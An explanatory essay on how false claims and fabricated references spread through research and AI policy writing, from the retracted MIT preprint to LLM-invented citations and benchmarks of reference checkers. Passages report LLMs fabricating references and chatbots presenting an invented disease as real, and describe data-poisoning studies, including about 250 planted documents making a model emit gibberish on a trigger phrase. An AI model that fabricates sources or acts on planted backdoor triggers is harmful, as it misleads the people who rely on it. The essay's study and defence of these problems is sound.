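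In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The preprint claimed to measure the effects of giving an AI tool to more than 1,000 researchers at an American company, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. Teams using the tool supposedly discovered 44% more new materials. Futurism adds that the gains came with lower job satisfaction among the researchers.

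The preprint spread quickly. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that two of MIT's leading economists praised it and that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, referred to it. No journal had published it, although Toner-Rodgers had submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

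On 16 May 2025 MIT disowned the preprint, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" (MIT, 2025). The statement does not explain what was wrong with the data, because student privacy laws and university policy prevented MIT from disclosing the outcome of its review. The preprint is no longer evidence for or against the claim that AI speeds up the discovery of materials, though other studies may yet find that it does.

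The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the preprint acknowledges in a footnote, had taken their concerns to MIT, and the university began a confidential review in early February. The Congressional Research Service issued its briefing on 27 March. On 1 April, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, gave a speech, *The transformative power of AI*, which Stanford lists among its sources on the case. In it she warned that early in a technological breakthrough "it is often hard to discern fact from fiction". Both institutions picked up the preprint after people at MIT had begun to doubt it, but more than six weeks before anyone outside the university could have known. There are good reasons to keep a misconduct review confidential, since the accused may be innocent, but a disputed result keeps spreading in the meantime.

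The correction reached some of these places quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) originally summarised three studies. The Service updated it on the day of MIT's statement, and the new version summarises two. The missing study is very probably Toner-Rodgers's. The original March version remains on EveryCRSReport, a public archive of these briefings, and a document that cited the briefing in April would not change unless its own author noticed the update.

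In January, *The Atlantic* devoted a podcast episode, *The Scientist vs. the Machine*, to the preprint. It later added an editor's note to the episode description to explain MIT's concerns and report that arXiv had removed the paper (The Atlantic, 2025). Toner-Rodgers had not asked arXiv to withdraw the paper when told to, so MIT wrote to arXiv itself, although it understood that only authors could request a withdrawal. According to the note, arXiv cited doubts about the data and requirements that had not been completed for an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people.

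This correction was close to the best case. A famous university published a blunt statement, two well-known economists put their names to it, and the press reported it because the original had been news. Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke up because the paper was affecting "discussions and projections about the effects of AI on science" even without publication. Effects on projections are harder to correct. An editor can add a note to a podcast, but an economist who raised a growth forecast slightly after reading the preprint may not cite it, and then no correction will reach the forecast.

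Two other claims from 2025 also carried MIT's name. A report from a project called NANDA said that 95% of organisations had got no return from generative AI. A paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, since withdrawn, tied 80% of attacks with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) to AI. Both figures are easy to remember but hard to interpret without their definitions. "No return" could mean that an organisation measured its return and found none, or that it never measured it. Suppose that, of 100 organisations, five report a profit from AI, 35 report no gain and 60 have not measured. Then 95% have shown no return, but one in eight of those that measured made a profit. Likewise, "tied to AI" could mean that AI helped carry out the attack, or only that the gang behind it was known to use AI for some purpose. A government deciding what to spend on defence against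 AI-driven attacks would need to know which was meant.

### When criticism spreads the claim

Corrections of older and more familiar claims do much worse. The Hawthorne effect is the idea that people behave differently, and in particular work harder, when they know someone is observing them. It is named after a factory where researchers studied workers in the 1920s and 1930s. Later scholars reexamined the original data and found little or no sign of the effect in it.

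In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) studied citations of three of these critiques. They read 613 articles that cited at least one of the critiques and recorded whether each article accepted the effect.

| Critique | Accepted the effect | Neutral | Rejected the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 197 | 63 | 17 |
| Jones, 1992 | 103 | 19 | 18 |
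| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 168 | 23 | 5 |

In total, 468 articles accepted the effect and 40 rejected it. Letrud and Hernes counted 404 of the 468 as citing a critique in support of the effect, which Greenberg calls citation diversion. Their broad definition includes articles that mentioned a critique only to explain how they had avoided the effect, but a scientist who takes steps to avoid an effect presumably thinks it exists.

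Many of these authors probably had not read what they cited. Jones's "Was There a Hawthorne Effect?" and Wickström and Bendix's paper both name the effect in their titles, so someone searching for a reference on it will find them and may not read as far as their conclusions.

The critiques may have persuaded more people than the counts show, because a researcher who read Jones and agreed would have little reason to mention the Hawthorne effect again. Letrud and Hernes acknowledge this and say that these silent researchers could even be the majority. But a newcomer can only read what is in print, where the effect's supporters outnumber its critics by almost 12 to one.

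The MIT correction should have an advantage over the Hawthorne critiques, which argued against a general idea that many other papers still supported. The correction told people to stop using one particular paper, and arXiv removed that paper, so a reader who follows a citation to it should at least discover a problem. That advantage is lost when a report repeats "44% more materials" without its source, because the reader has no citation to follow.

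### What LLM drafting adds

This process doesn't require an LLM. Greenberg's network ended in 2007, and the Hawthorne effect is older. There is also no public evidence that an LLM wrote Toner-Rodgers's preprint, the NANDA report or the ransomware paper. But LLMs can speed up several steps of the process.

The clearest change is that more papers are being written. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's complaint that LLMs have made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new results. Review articles are the obvious example, and Greenberg found that most of the amplification came from reviews. ArXiv now accepts review articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference has accepted them.

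Even a moderate rise in output greatly increases the number of copies of an error after several rounds of citation. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted LLMs posted between 36% and 60% more preprints, depending on the repository. Suppose 40% more documents cite each copy of an error, 4.2 instead of three, and one writer in ten still checks. The fourth round then produces about 204 copies instead of 53. More than a third of writers would have to check to bring that number back to 53. This assumes that the additional documents receive as many citations as the others, and many LLM-written papers may receive none.

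An LLM may also change which sources people cite. Niimi found that a model without web search reliably reproduced references only for famous papers. A writer who asks such a model for a source will therefore tend to get one that is already widely cited, which would strengthen any existing citation bias. However, Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM adopters cited newer and less famous work, perhaps because their tools could search. The effect probably depends on whether the writer relies on the model's memory or a search engine.

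Summaries are a more general risk. An LLM that reduces a 60-page report to three sentences has to leave out most of the conditions on its findings, and the headline number is likely to remain. People also drop conditions when they summarize, but they have usually at least seen the methods section and might remember that the survey took place at a technology fair. If a writer works only from an LLM's summary, nobody involved has read the conditions.

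LLMs can also make copies harder to recognise. When people copy a sentence word for word, a search for the phrase will often lead back to the original. An LLM can reword the sentence each time without any effort from the writer, so 20 documents that all depend on one survey can look like 20 separate reports of the same finding. A reader would have to follow the citations in each one to discover that they share a source.

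## Do false claims and fabricated references get into the models themselves?

Some false claims and fabricated references do get into models, either through training or through retrieval (looking up documents to answer a question). At least one nonsense scientific term seems to have got into several models through training. An invented eye disease appeared in chatbots' answers within weeks, which is too fast for training, so the chatbots probably retrieved it from the web.

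An error is harder to correct when a model learned it in training than when it found it through retrieval. A claim learned in training stays until the developer changes the model, and the user sees no source for it. Retrieved claims usually come with a link, and the answer can change as soon as the search tool finds a correction.

### Invented works in Google Scholar

People often search Google Scholar to check that a paper exists, but it lists references from other papers' bibliographies as well as papers it has found. The online publication Information Matters explains that a nonexistent paper can therefore appear there once somebody cites it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that references to nonexistent works increasingly appear in Google Scholar already, because other papers cite them. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives it audited.

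Suppose an LLM invents a study and a preprint cites it. Google Scholar indexes the preprint's reference list and creates an entry for the study. A second author gets the same reference from the preprint or the same LLM, searches for the title, finds the entry, and cites the study too. When a reviewer looks it up, the study has two citations and looks like any other obscure paper.

The audit by Zhao and colleagues has the same weakness. A fabricated reference passes their Google Scholar check once three papers have copied it. Subtracting the baseline rate corrects for real works that failed the check, but not for invented ones that passed. If copying becomes more common, such an audit will miss a growing share of fabricated references, starting with the most widely copied.

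The names on a fabricated reference can also make it more convincing. On arXiv, these names are less likely than the names on a real reference to match anyone who has published. But Zhao and colleagues found that when a name does match someone, that person has on average 68.8% more publications than the people named on comparable real references. A reader who recognises a famous name may not check any further.

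Databases also contain errors about real papers, which can make a real citation look fabricated. Sakai and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar had cut off the end of the title of a real paper on evaluating language models, so an author who copied the entry would have seemed to cite a paper that doesn't exist. Google Scholar also listed a paper from the ACL 2024 conference that its supposed authors never published there.

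The spread of made-up references is not new. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) attributes the spread of one, which Elsevier had used as a formatting example, to sloppy writing, poor quality control and possibly a software bug. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes another nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar.

Tay also describes how some academic search tools keep LLMs from inventing references. The tools retrieve papers from a fixed collection and copy the citation details from its records, so the LLM never writes them. This almost eliminates fabricated references as long as the collection contains only real papers. If a fabricated paper gets into the collection, the tool will cite it, and the citation will match the record.

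### A nonsense phrase learned in training

The best-documented case of an error entering models through training is "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a real technique. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to two unrelated accidents. Software digitising two papers from the 1950s read straight across the columns and joined "vegetative" on the left to "electron" on the right. Then, in 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, apparently in place of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

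The researchers asked several models to complete passages from the original papers. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one passage, the 17 completions that GPT-3.5 rated most likely all contained the phrase. The phrase also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since replaced.

Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. This inference is reasonable, but GPT-3 was also more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of their training data. The test also used passages from the papers themselves, so it shows that the models had learned the phrase in that setting, but not that they would recommend the technique to someone choosing a microscope.

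It's less clear whether models then put the phrase into new papers. By April 2025 it appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar, and had become more common in the 2020s. But according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a chemist had already reported finding it in a published paper in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. That paper also matched an advertisement selling authorship. Most of the papers had authors from Iran, so the same translation error, or copying within one network, could explain many of them without an LLM.

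Publishers were slow to correct the phrase. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024, and MDPI changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in another. Elsevier at first defended a third. The journal's editor told Retraction Watch, through a spokesperson, that the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction, but for a while anyone compiling a training corpus would have found the phrase in a reputable journal whose editor defended it.

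### An invented eye disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania. It supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people exposed to too much blue light from screens. The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, all under false names.

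The papers contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, at least one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some answers followed direct questions about the disease, and others followed questions about symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that when she described the symptoms, a chatbot would usually suggest conditions like conjunctivitis and allergies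 before bixonimania.

She designed the experiment to show students how text passes from Common Crawl into a model. But training probably doesn't explain the first answers, because the first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and developers usually need months to train and release a model on new text. Gemini's answer included the invented cause, so it had presumably found one of the planted documents through a search. Copilot's sentence would fit any made-up disease, so a chatbot that accepted the user's question could have written it without finding anything.

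The chatbots' answers from 2025 could have come from training, retrieval or both. To separate the two, the team would have needed to ask the same questions with web search switched off. They could also have asked about a second invented disease that nobody had posted online, to see how often chatbots treat a disease as real without any source. Neither account reports such a test. The experiment is strong evidence that chatbots repeated obviously false grey literature, but it doesn't show well whether the false claims reached them through training or retrieval.

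A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, also described bixonimania as an emerging condition, citing one of the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the models more likely to present the disease as real, which is plausible, though she gave no before-and-after comparison. *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026, and the preprint server removed both preprints. After *Nature* reported the experiment in April, several chatbots gave corrected answers. Such a quick change again suggests retrieval, although developers may also have intervened.

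Retrieval can also fail without planted papers. *New sources of inaccuracy* describes how, in February 2025, the AI-written summary above Google's search results cited as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. The problem is subtler on policy questions. Australia's ADM+S Centre examined AI summaries about "15-minute cities", a planning idea in which people live close to shops, schools and other services. Conspiracy theorists falsely claim that the idea is a plan to control people's movements, and 12.5% of the summaries presented such claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

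### How much false text does it take?

Alber and colleagues tested the training route directly in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They replaced a tiny part of the Pile, a public training corpus, with false LLM-written medical text and trained models on the altered corpus. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when 0.001% of the corpus was false, harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%. In a corpus of 100 billion words, 0.001% is a million words, or 2,000 articles of 500 words each.

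The altered models did as well as before on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the change. Alber and colleagues also tested a program that checked each answer against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though almost one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

NYU Langone, the hospital where members of the team work, says in its summary that they injected misinformation into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4". This can't be true, because outsiders can't retrain GPT-4, and the same summary says the attack was on the Pile. Someone who quoted only the GPT-4 sentence would be claiming that researchers had corrupted a commercial chatbot.

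The number of false documents may matter more than their share of the training data. In 2025 Souly and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models of very different sizes, although the larger ones were trained on far more ordinary text. Learning to produce gibberish in response to a phrase is much simpler than learning to repeat a false claim as fact, so 250 can't be taken as the number of documents needed to teach a model misinformation.

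Both experiments planted text that all pushed the model in one direction, which ordinary fabricated references don't do. If 1,000 papers each invent a different study, each invention appears only once in the training data. Since GPT-4.1 reliably reproduced only very famous references in Niimi's test, models are unlikely to memorise most fabricated ones. A model is more likely to learn a misleading number that 1,000 documents repeat, especially if hardly any document contradicts it. For AI policy, the greater danger from training is probably a famous statistic repeated without its conditions, such as the claim that 95% of organisations got no return from AI.

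### Model collapse

A broader fear is that models will get worse as LLM-written text makes up more of their training data. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) popularised the idea in *Nature* with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new corpus, trained the next model on that corpus, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

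When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare facts disappear first. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a model that generates 1,000 new documents and includes the fact at the same rate has a 37% chance of never including it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the fact is missing, a model trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output.

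The main objection is that developers don't throw away the old text. Even in the original experiment, keeping 10% of the human-written data made the decline much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the old data in each generation and keeping it while adding new data. They found that keeping it prevented collapse in several kinds of model, and they proved this for linear regression.

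The reason is easiest to see if every batch of data is the same size. When each generation replaces the data, every new model inherits the previous model's error and adds a full helping of its own, so the expected squared error after *n* generations is *n* times the first. When the data accumulate, the *i*-th batch is only 1/*i* of the total, so its random error shifts the result by only 1/*i* as much. The squared error then grows as

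1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original if the data are replaced but only about 1.55 times if they accumulate.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) replies that even a small fixed share of synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. The two sides disagree partly because one defines collapse as runaway errors and the other as lost progress. Models have continued to improve rapidly while LLM-written text has spread across the web, so dramatic collapse has not happened. Developers also deliberately train on synthetic text, but they select it for quality rather than feeding a model everything its predecessor wrote.

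This debate has little to do with whether models learn particular false claims. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* warns that future models will learn today's fabricated references and cites Shumailov and colleagues, but their experiment measured a general loss of quality and variety. Old human-written text can keep a model fluent and varied without correcting a false statistic. If developers add to a corpus and never remove anything, the documents that contain the statistic stay in it too.

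### What developers filter and disclose

Before training on web text, developers remove duplicates and spam, and often use a classifier to choose pages that look like good writing. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, for example, describes a filter that favoured Common Crawl pages resembling text the company considered high quality. FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus, contains web pages selected with the help of an LLM's ratings of their educational value. Such filters improve models, but they select mainly for how a page reads, so a scanned journal article or a polished consultancy report will usually pass whether or not its claims are true.

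A developer can filter out a known error by searching for it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that removing every page with "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove the articles that explain the mistake, including their own. A model trained on the remaining pages would be less likely to use the phrase but also less able to warn anyone about it. Such filters also can't find errors that nobody has noticed.

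Removing retracted papers is more practical, because Crossref offers a free list of retractions. Developers seldom say whether they use it. Filtering with the list would have done little in the cases above, since only one paper with the nonsense phrase had been retracted by February 2025. Publishers had also taken no action on nearly all the papers in which Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references. Preprints and government reports often have no formal retraction system, so a list of retracted journal articles would miss much of the evidence used in AI policy.

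A training corpus that ends before November 2022 contains hardly any text written with ChatGPT, but it still contains the older human errors and is useless for questions about recent policy. A later cut-off can fall between a claim and its correction. Training data that ended in March 2025 could include months of coverage of Toner-Rodgers's preprint, but not MIT's statement disowning it that May. A model trained on that data could still find the statement if it searched the web.

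Outsiders can rarely check this for commercial models. Snoswell and colleagues say that OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of their training data, and that copyright takedowns have hampered attempts to reconstruct some datasets. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. Such a summary might show that a developer collected pages from a government's website, but it would not show whether a particular report was among them.

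### From a policy report to a chatbot's answer

No published study seems to have traced a false claim about AI policy from a report into a training corpus and then into a model's output, so how often this happens is unknown. Each step is plausible, because governments and think tanks post their reports on the open web, where crawlers can collect them, and the microscopy case suggests that models can learn errors from published documents.

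The invented articles in South Africa's draft AI policy would make a poor test of whether fabricated references get into models. A later model might cite a title like "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa" because the draft was in its training data, but it could easily generate such a generic title without that.

A specific number would work better. Researchers could choose a false figure with unusual wording and a known publication date, confirm that the report containing it is in a model's training corpus, and ask the model about the subject with web search switched off. They would also need to ask a similar model trained on the same corpus without the report. If only the first model gave the figure, the report would be the likely cause. If newspapers or other reports had repeated the figure, the researchers would have to remove those copies too. Otherwise, they could show only that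 the model had learned the figure from some source, not that the source was the report.

Outsiders can check whether a false claim is in a model's training data if the developer publishes that data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace finds passages in it that match a model's answer word for word. The tool would miss a claim that the model had reworded, and most officials don't use OLMo. For the leading commercial models, outsiders can compare answers from before and after a report appears, but they can't confirm that the developer trained on the report.

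## How well do tools for checking references and claims work?

Reference checkers catch most references to works that don't exist, but most of their warnings are about real works, so a person still has to check each warning. Software that compares a sentence with its source scores well on errors that researchers created to test it. The evidence on real errors is older and less encouraging.

Fully checking a citation means finding out whether the source exists, whether its details are cited correctly, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether the figure it reports is reliable. Each step is usually harder than the one before. Detectors of LLM-written text do none of these checks, because they examine only style.

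### Does the source exist?

The quickest way to check a reference is to look up its DOI, a permanent code that the publisher registers, usually with Crossref. Most journal articles have one. The tool compares the registered title, authors and year with those in the reference. If there is no DOI, it searches for the title in the Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar databases. It has to allow for small differences, because authors drop subtitles and make typing errors, but if it allows too much difference, it will accept an invented title that resembles a real one.

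A lookup by DOI or by title can miss a real work. Naddaf and Quill describe a test in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often a wrong DOI. Title searches fail for other reasons. Tay ran a checker on 100 references from two academic search tools, and all seven it flagged as suspicious were real. Some had no DOI, the databases listed others under the title of a different version, and one title had "Unseen" in place of "Cite Unseen".

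With policy documents, the databases often don't list the source. Laws, ministry reports and agency web pages seldom have a DOI. The databases also have patchy coverage of journals in languages other than English. When Naddaf and Quill checked the 100 publications that software had ranked as most suspicious, 22 cited genuine works and 13 remained unclear, some because they cited regional journals in other languages. Naboulsi found that database lookup alone agreed with human checkers on only 46% of a sample, partly because it can't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one that the databases don't cover.

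*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five free checkers on 104 references that people had verified by hand. Of these, 33 had a problem such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or a dead DOI, and 71 were sound.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
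| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, and one of them contained 26 of the 33 problems, so the ranking could easily change with a different sample. But every checker wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references, partly because of mistakes in reading PDF files.

Using a single database creates the opposite risk. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports a test of a tool that searches only Semantic Scholar. The tool flagged 66 of 100 known fabrications, found a partial match for 28 and missed six. The test included no sound references, so it doesn't measure how often the tool wrongly flags them.

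Chatbots used to be worse than guessing at judging whether references were valid. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models web search and asked them to judge 100 references, half of them valid. On average the models were right 38% of the time. The best, ERNIE, reached 56% by marking all 50 invalid references as invalid, along with 44 of the 50 valid ones.

### Are its details right?

A reference can point to a real work and still have the wrong year, journal or authors. Checkers need a rule for when such errors amount to fabrication. Naboulsi counts a reference to a real paper with the wrong year as real, but counts one that combines a real title with another paper's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists.

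Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, present CiteTracer, which compares each part of a reference separately and has a third verdict, "potential", for references that a person needs to check. To test it, they took real references and altered one detail in each, for example by moving the year by up to five years. When it read the references from PDF files, CiteTracer caught 1,130 of 1,132 altered references and wrongly called 69 of 1,015 sound ones (6.8%) hallucinated. Of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference papers, it judged none to be real and left 28 for a person to decide.

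Hallucinator caught only 24% of the altered references in the same benchmark, even with cleanly formatted input. It relies on titles and authors, and about two-thirds of the alterations changed other details. GPT-5.5, a chatbot model that OpenAI has since replaced, caught 97% and wrongly flagged 6% of sound references. But when the databases could neither confirm nor contradict a detail, it usually labelled the reference as hallucinated.

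CiteTracer's accuracy would matter less for a policy report, because the software leaves blog posts, code repositories and other non-academic sources for a person to check, and the benchmark therefore excluded them. If 300 of a report's 500 references are to such sources, a person will still have to check those 300.

### Why most warnings are false

Even an excellent checker gives mostly false warnings when few references are fabricated. Suppose that 0.4% of references are fabricated, roughly the rate on arXiv in August 2025, and that a checker catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Of 100,000 references, 400 are fabricated and 99,600 are sound. The checker correctly flags 396 and wrongly flags 996, so only 28% of its flags are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is:

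π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

Here π is the share of references that are fabricated, *s* is the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* is the share of sound references that it wrongly flags. Raising *s* to 100% barely changes the share of flagged references that are fabricated, but cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% raises that share to 80%.

A second check by a person also helps a lot. If someone examines all 1,392 flagged references and judges 95% of both the real and the fabricated ones correctly, they will confirm 376 fabricated references and mistake 50 sound ones for fabrications, so 88% of the confirmed cases will be right. Together, the software and the person catch 94% of the fabricated references. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic because both may fail to verify an article in a foreign journal with no online archive.

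Naddaf and Quill used a simple routine for the human step. They followed the link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked in the archives of the cited journal. If each reference takes 15 minutes, the cost for a 500-reference report with two fabricated references depends almost entirely on the false alarms:

| Method | References to check by hand | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Checker that catches 99% and wrongly flags 1% | 7 | Under 2 hours |
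| CiteTracer, at its rates for PDF files | 36 | 9 hours |
| RefChecker, at its rates in the 104-reference test | 254 | About 64 hours |
| No software | 500 | 125 hours |

Fifteen minutes may be too little. Assuming they worked on nothing else for the month, the sixteen people who checked references for Xu and colleagues took about an hour on each one. At that pace, reviewing even the seven flags from the best checker would take most of a working day.

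Checkers can wrongly flag fewer sound references in practice than in these tests. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for people to check. Even if all of those were sound, it wrongly flagged only about 1.3% of sound references, compared with 37% in CiteTracer's benchmark. One likely reason is that about two-thirds of the benchmark's sound references had deliberate variations, such as abbreviated journal names.

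Li, Lin and Ma collected 807 fabricated references that had led the ICLR chairs to reject papers. If all of them came from GPTZero's screening, the chairs confirmed about one in 11 of its flags. More of the flags may have been correct, because the chairs needed to confirm only one fabricated reference to reject a paper.

### Does the source support the sentence?

To check support, software has to find the relevant passage in the source and compare its meaning with the citing sentence. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BibAgent*, a different team from CiteTracer's, describe a system that does this in stages:

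1. It picks the ten paragraphs of the source that are closest in meaning to the citing sentence, then narrows them to three.
2. A small model reads these paragraphs three sentences at a time and estimates whether they support or contradict the citing sentence. If it is more than 90% sure, BibAgent accepts the answer.
3. Otherwise, a large model judges the passages several times and the majority decides. If fewer than 60% of its judgements agree, BibAgent gives no verdict and shows a person the passages.

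The team tested BibAgent on 6,350 false citations of 254 papers. An LLM had written the citations, and experts had checked them. With GPT-5 as its large model, BibAgent identified and correctly explained 98.8% of them. GPT-5 alone, with the whole paper in one prompt, did so for 92.1%.

These scores overstate BibAgent's accuracy because it had three attempts at each case and needed only one to be correct. A system that is right 80% of the time would score 99% this way if its attempts were independent. Every test case was also a false citation, so the results don't show how often BibAgent would reject a correct one.

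When a source is behind a paywall, BibAgent infers its content from how other papers describe it, and gives no verdict if it finds fewer than six such papers. With GPT-5, this method worked in 80.3% of cases, against 36.2% when GPT-5 searched the web. BibAgent's developers acknowledge that it can reproduce widely shared misconceptions, and it probably will if most papers misread a source. For example, most articles that cite the critiques of the Hawthorne effect accept the effect, so BibAgent might well conclude that the critiques support it.

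In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, among them GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citing sentences, including some with correct citations. They gave the models the relevant passage from each source and asked them to label each citation "correct" or as one of nine kinds of error. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most citations of a given kind and is usually right when it reports one.

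The models were good at identifying passages unrelated to the claim (0.92 to 0.99) and fairly good at identifying wrong numbers (0.73 to 0.87). They were bad at identifying claims that the source supported only in part (0.19 to 0.43) or that overgeneralized a specific finding (0.28 to 0.53), which is the error that turns "40% of companies at a technology fair" into "40% of companies". Some of these scores may be low because a model noticed an error but gave it the wrong label.

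Liu and colleagues report scores of 0.92 to 0.97 for the simpler question of whether a citation is right or wrong, but these scores can't be correct. Each is the average of a model's F1 for correct citations and its F1 for incorrect ones. They report F1s of 0.78 to 0.86 for correct citations, so the average couldn't exceed 0.93 even if a model's F1 for incorrect citations were a perfect 1.

Real errors seem harder to detect. For *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024), annotators checked 3,063 citations of 100 well-known papers and found errors in 39%. One citation gave the share of patients lost before treatment as 32%, where the source gave 23%. GPT-4 had to find the evidence itself and classify each citation as accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant, and it reached an average F1 of only 0.45 across the three classes. Current models are far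 stronger, but a fair test of them would use real errors like these. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports similar difficulty in law, where judging whether a cited page supports a claim remains hard even when the authority is known to be real.

### How often do people misquote their sources?

Unsupported citations by LLMs should be compared with those made by people. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9% of quotations in medical papers contain errors, which is fairly typical. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two other checks. In one, 18.8% of 3,347 citations in psychology journals were not accurate, and in the other, 25% of 250 citations in leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science* contained errors. *MyCites* reports that 7.2% of 306 citations in ecology had no support in the source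 and another 11.1% were open to a different reading.

Sarol and colleagues' 39% is higher partly because they also counted ambiguous citations, and citations to a paper that took the fact from another source, as errors.

The error rate also depends on how errors are counted. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the medical error rate at 25.4%. Most of the drop to the later figure comes from dividing the errors by the number of quotations instead of the number of references. Papers quote each reference about 1.56 times on average, so 25 errors in 100 references become 25 errors in 156 quotations, or 16%. When the researchers recalculated their old estimate this way, it fell to 17.0%.

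LLMs have done worse than this when writing on their own. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which the cited sources failed to support about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search. The same study found that 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported. This is a different measure, because a single unsupported statement means the whole response is not fully supported. If one statement in ten is unsupported, 52% of seven-statement responses will contain at least one.

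GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers checked its answers uncorrected, whereas authors and usually reviewers had a chance to correct the medical papers. A fair comparison would require checkers to apply the same definition of an error to papers written with and without LLMs, without knowing which were which. Baethge and Jergas found that studies had rarely examined grey literature, so its reviewers also lack a human error rate to compare against.

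Because unsupported citations are common, even a mediocre support checker gives useful warnings. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong quotations and also flags 10% of correct ones. Of 1,000 quotations, 169 are wrong, and the checker flags 152 wrong ones and 83 correct ones. About 65% of its flags are right, which is more than twice the share for the existence checker, even though the existence checker is far more accurate.

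### Is the number itself sound?

A correct citation can still lead to a wrong number. Nature's *AI agents sniff out decades-old errors in scientific literature* reports that researchers using AI agents to audit old papers found mistakes that included wrong boiling points. Boiling points are easy to compare with other measurements. A survey that nobody has repeated gives the software little to compare, so a policy analyst has to trace the number by hand:

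1. Find the first source. Follow the citations back to whoever collected the data, and open that document instead of relying on a summary.
2. Write down the numerator and what it counts. Baethge and Jergas mention a paper that referred to "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.
3. Write down the denominator, including how many people or firms were asked and how many answered. Then recalculate the percentage.
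4. Write down when the data were collected, which may be long before publication, and who paid for the work.
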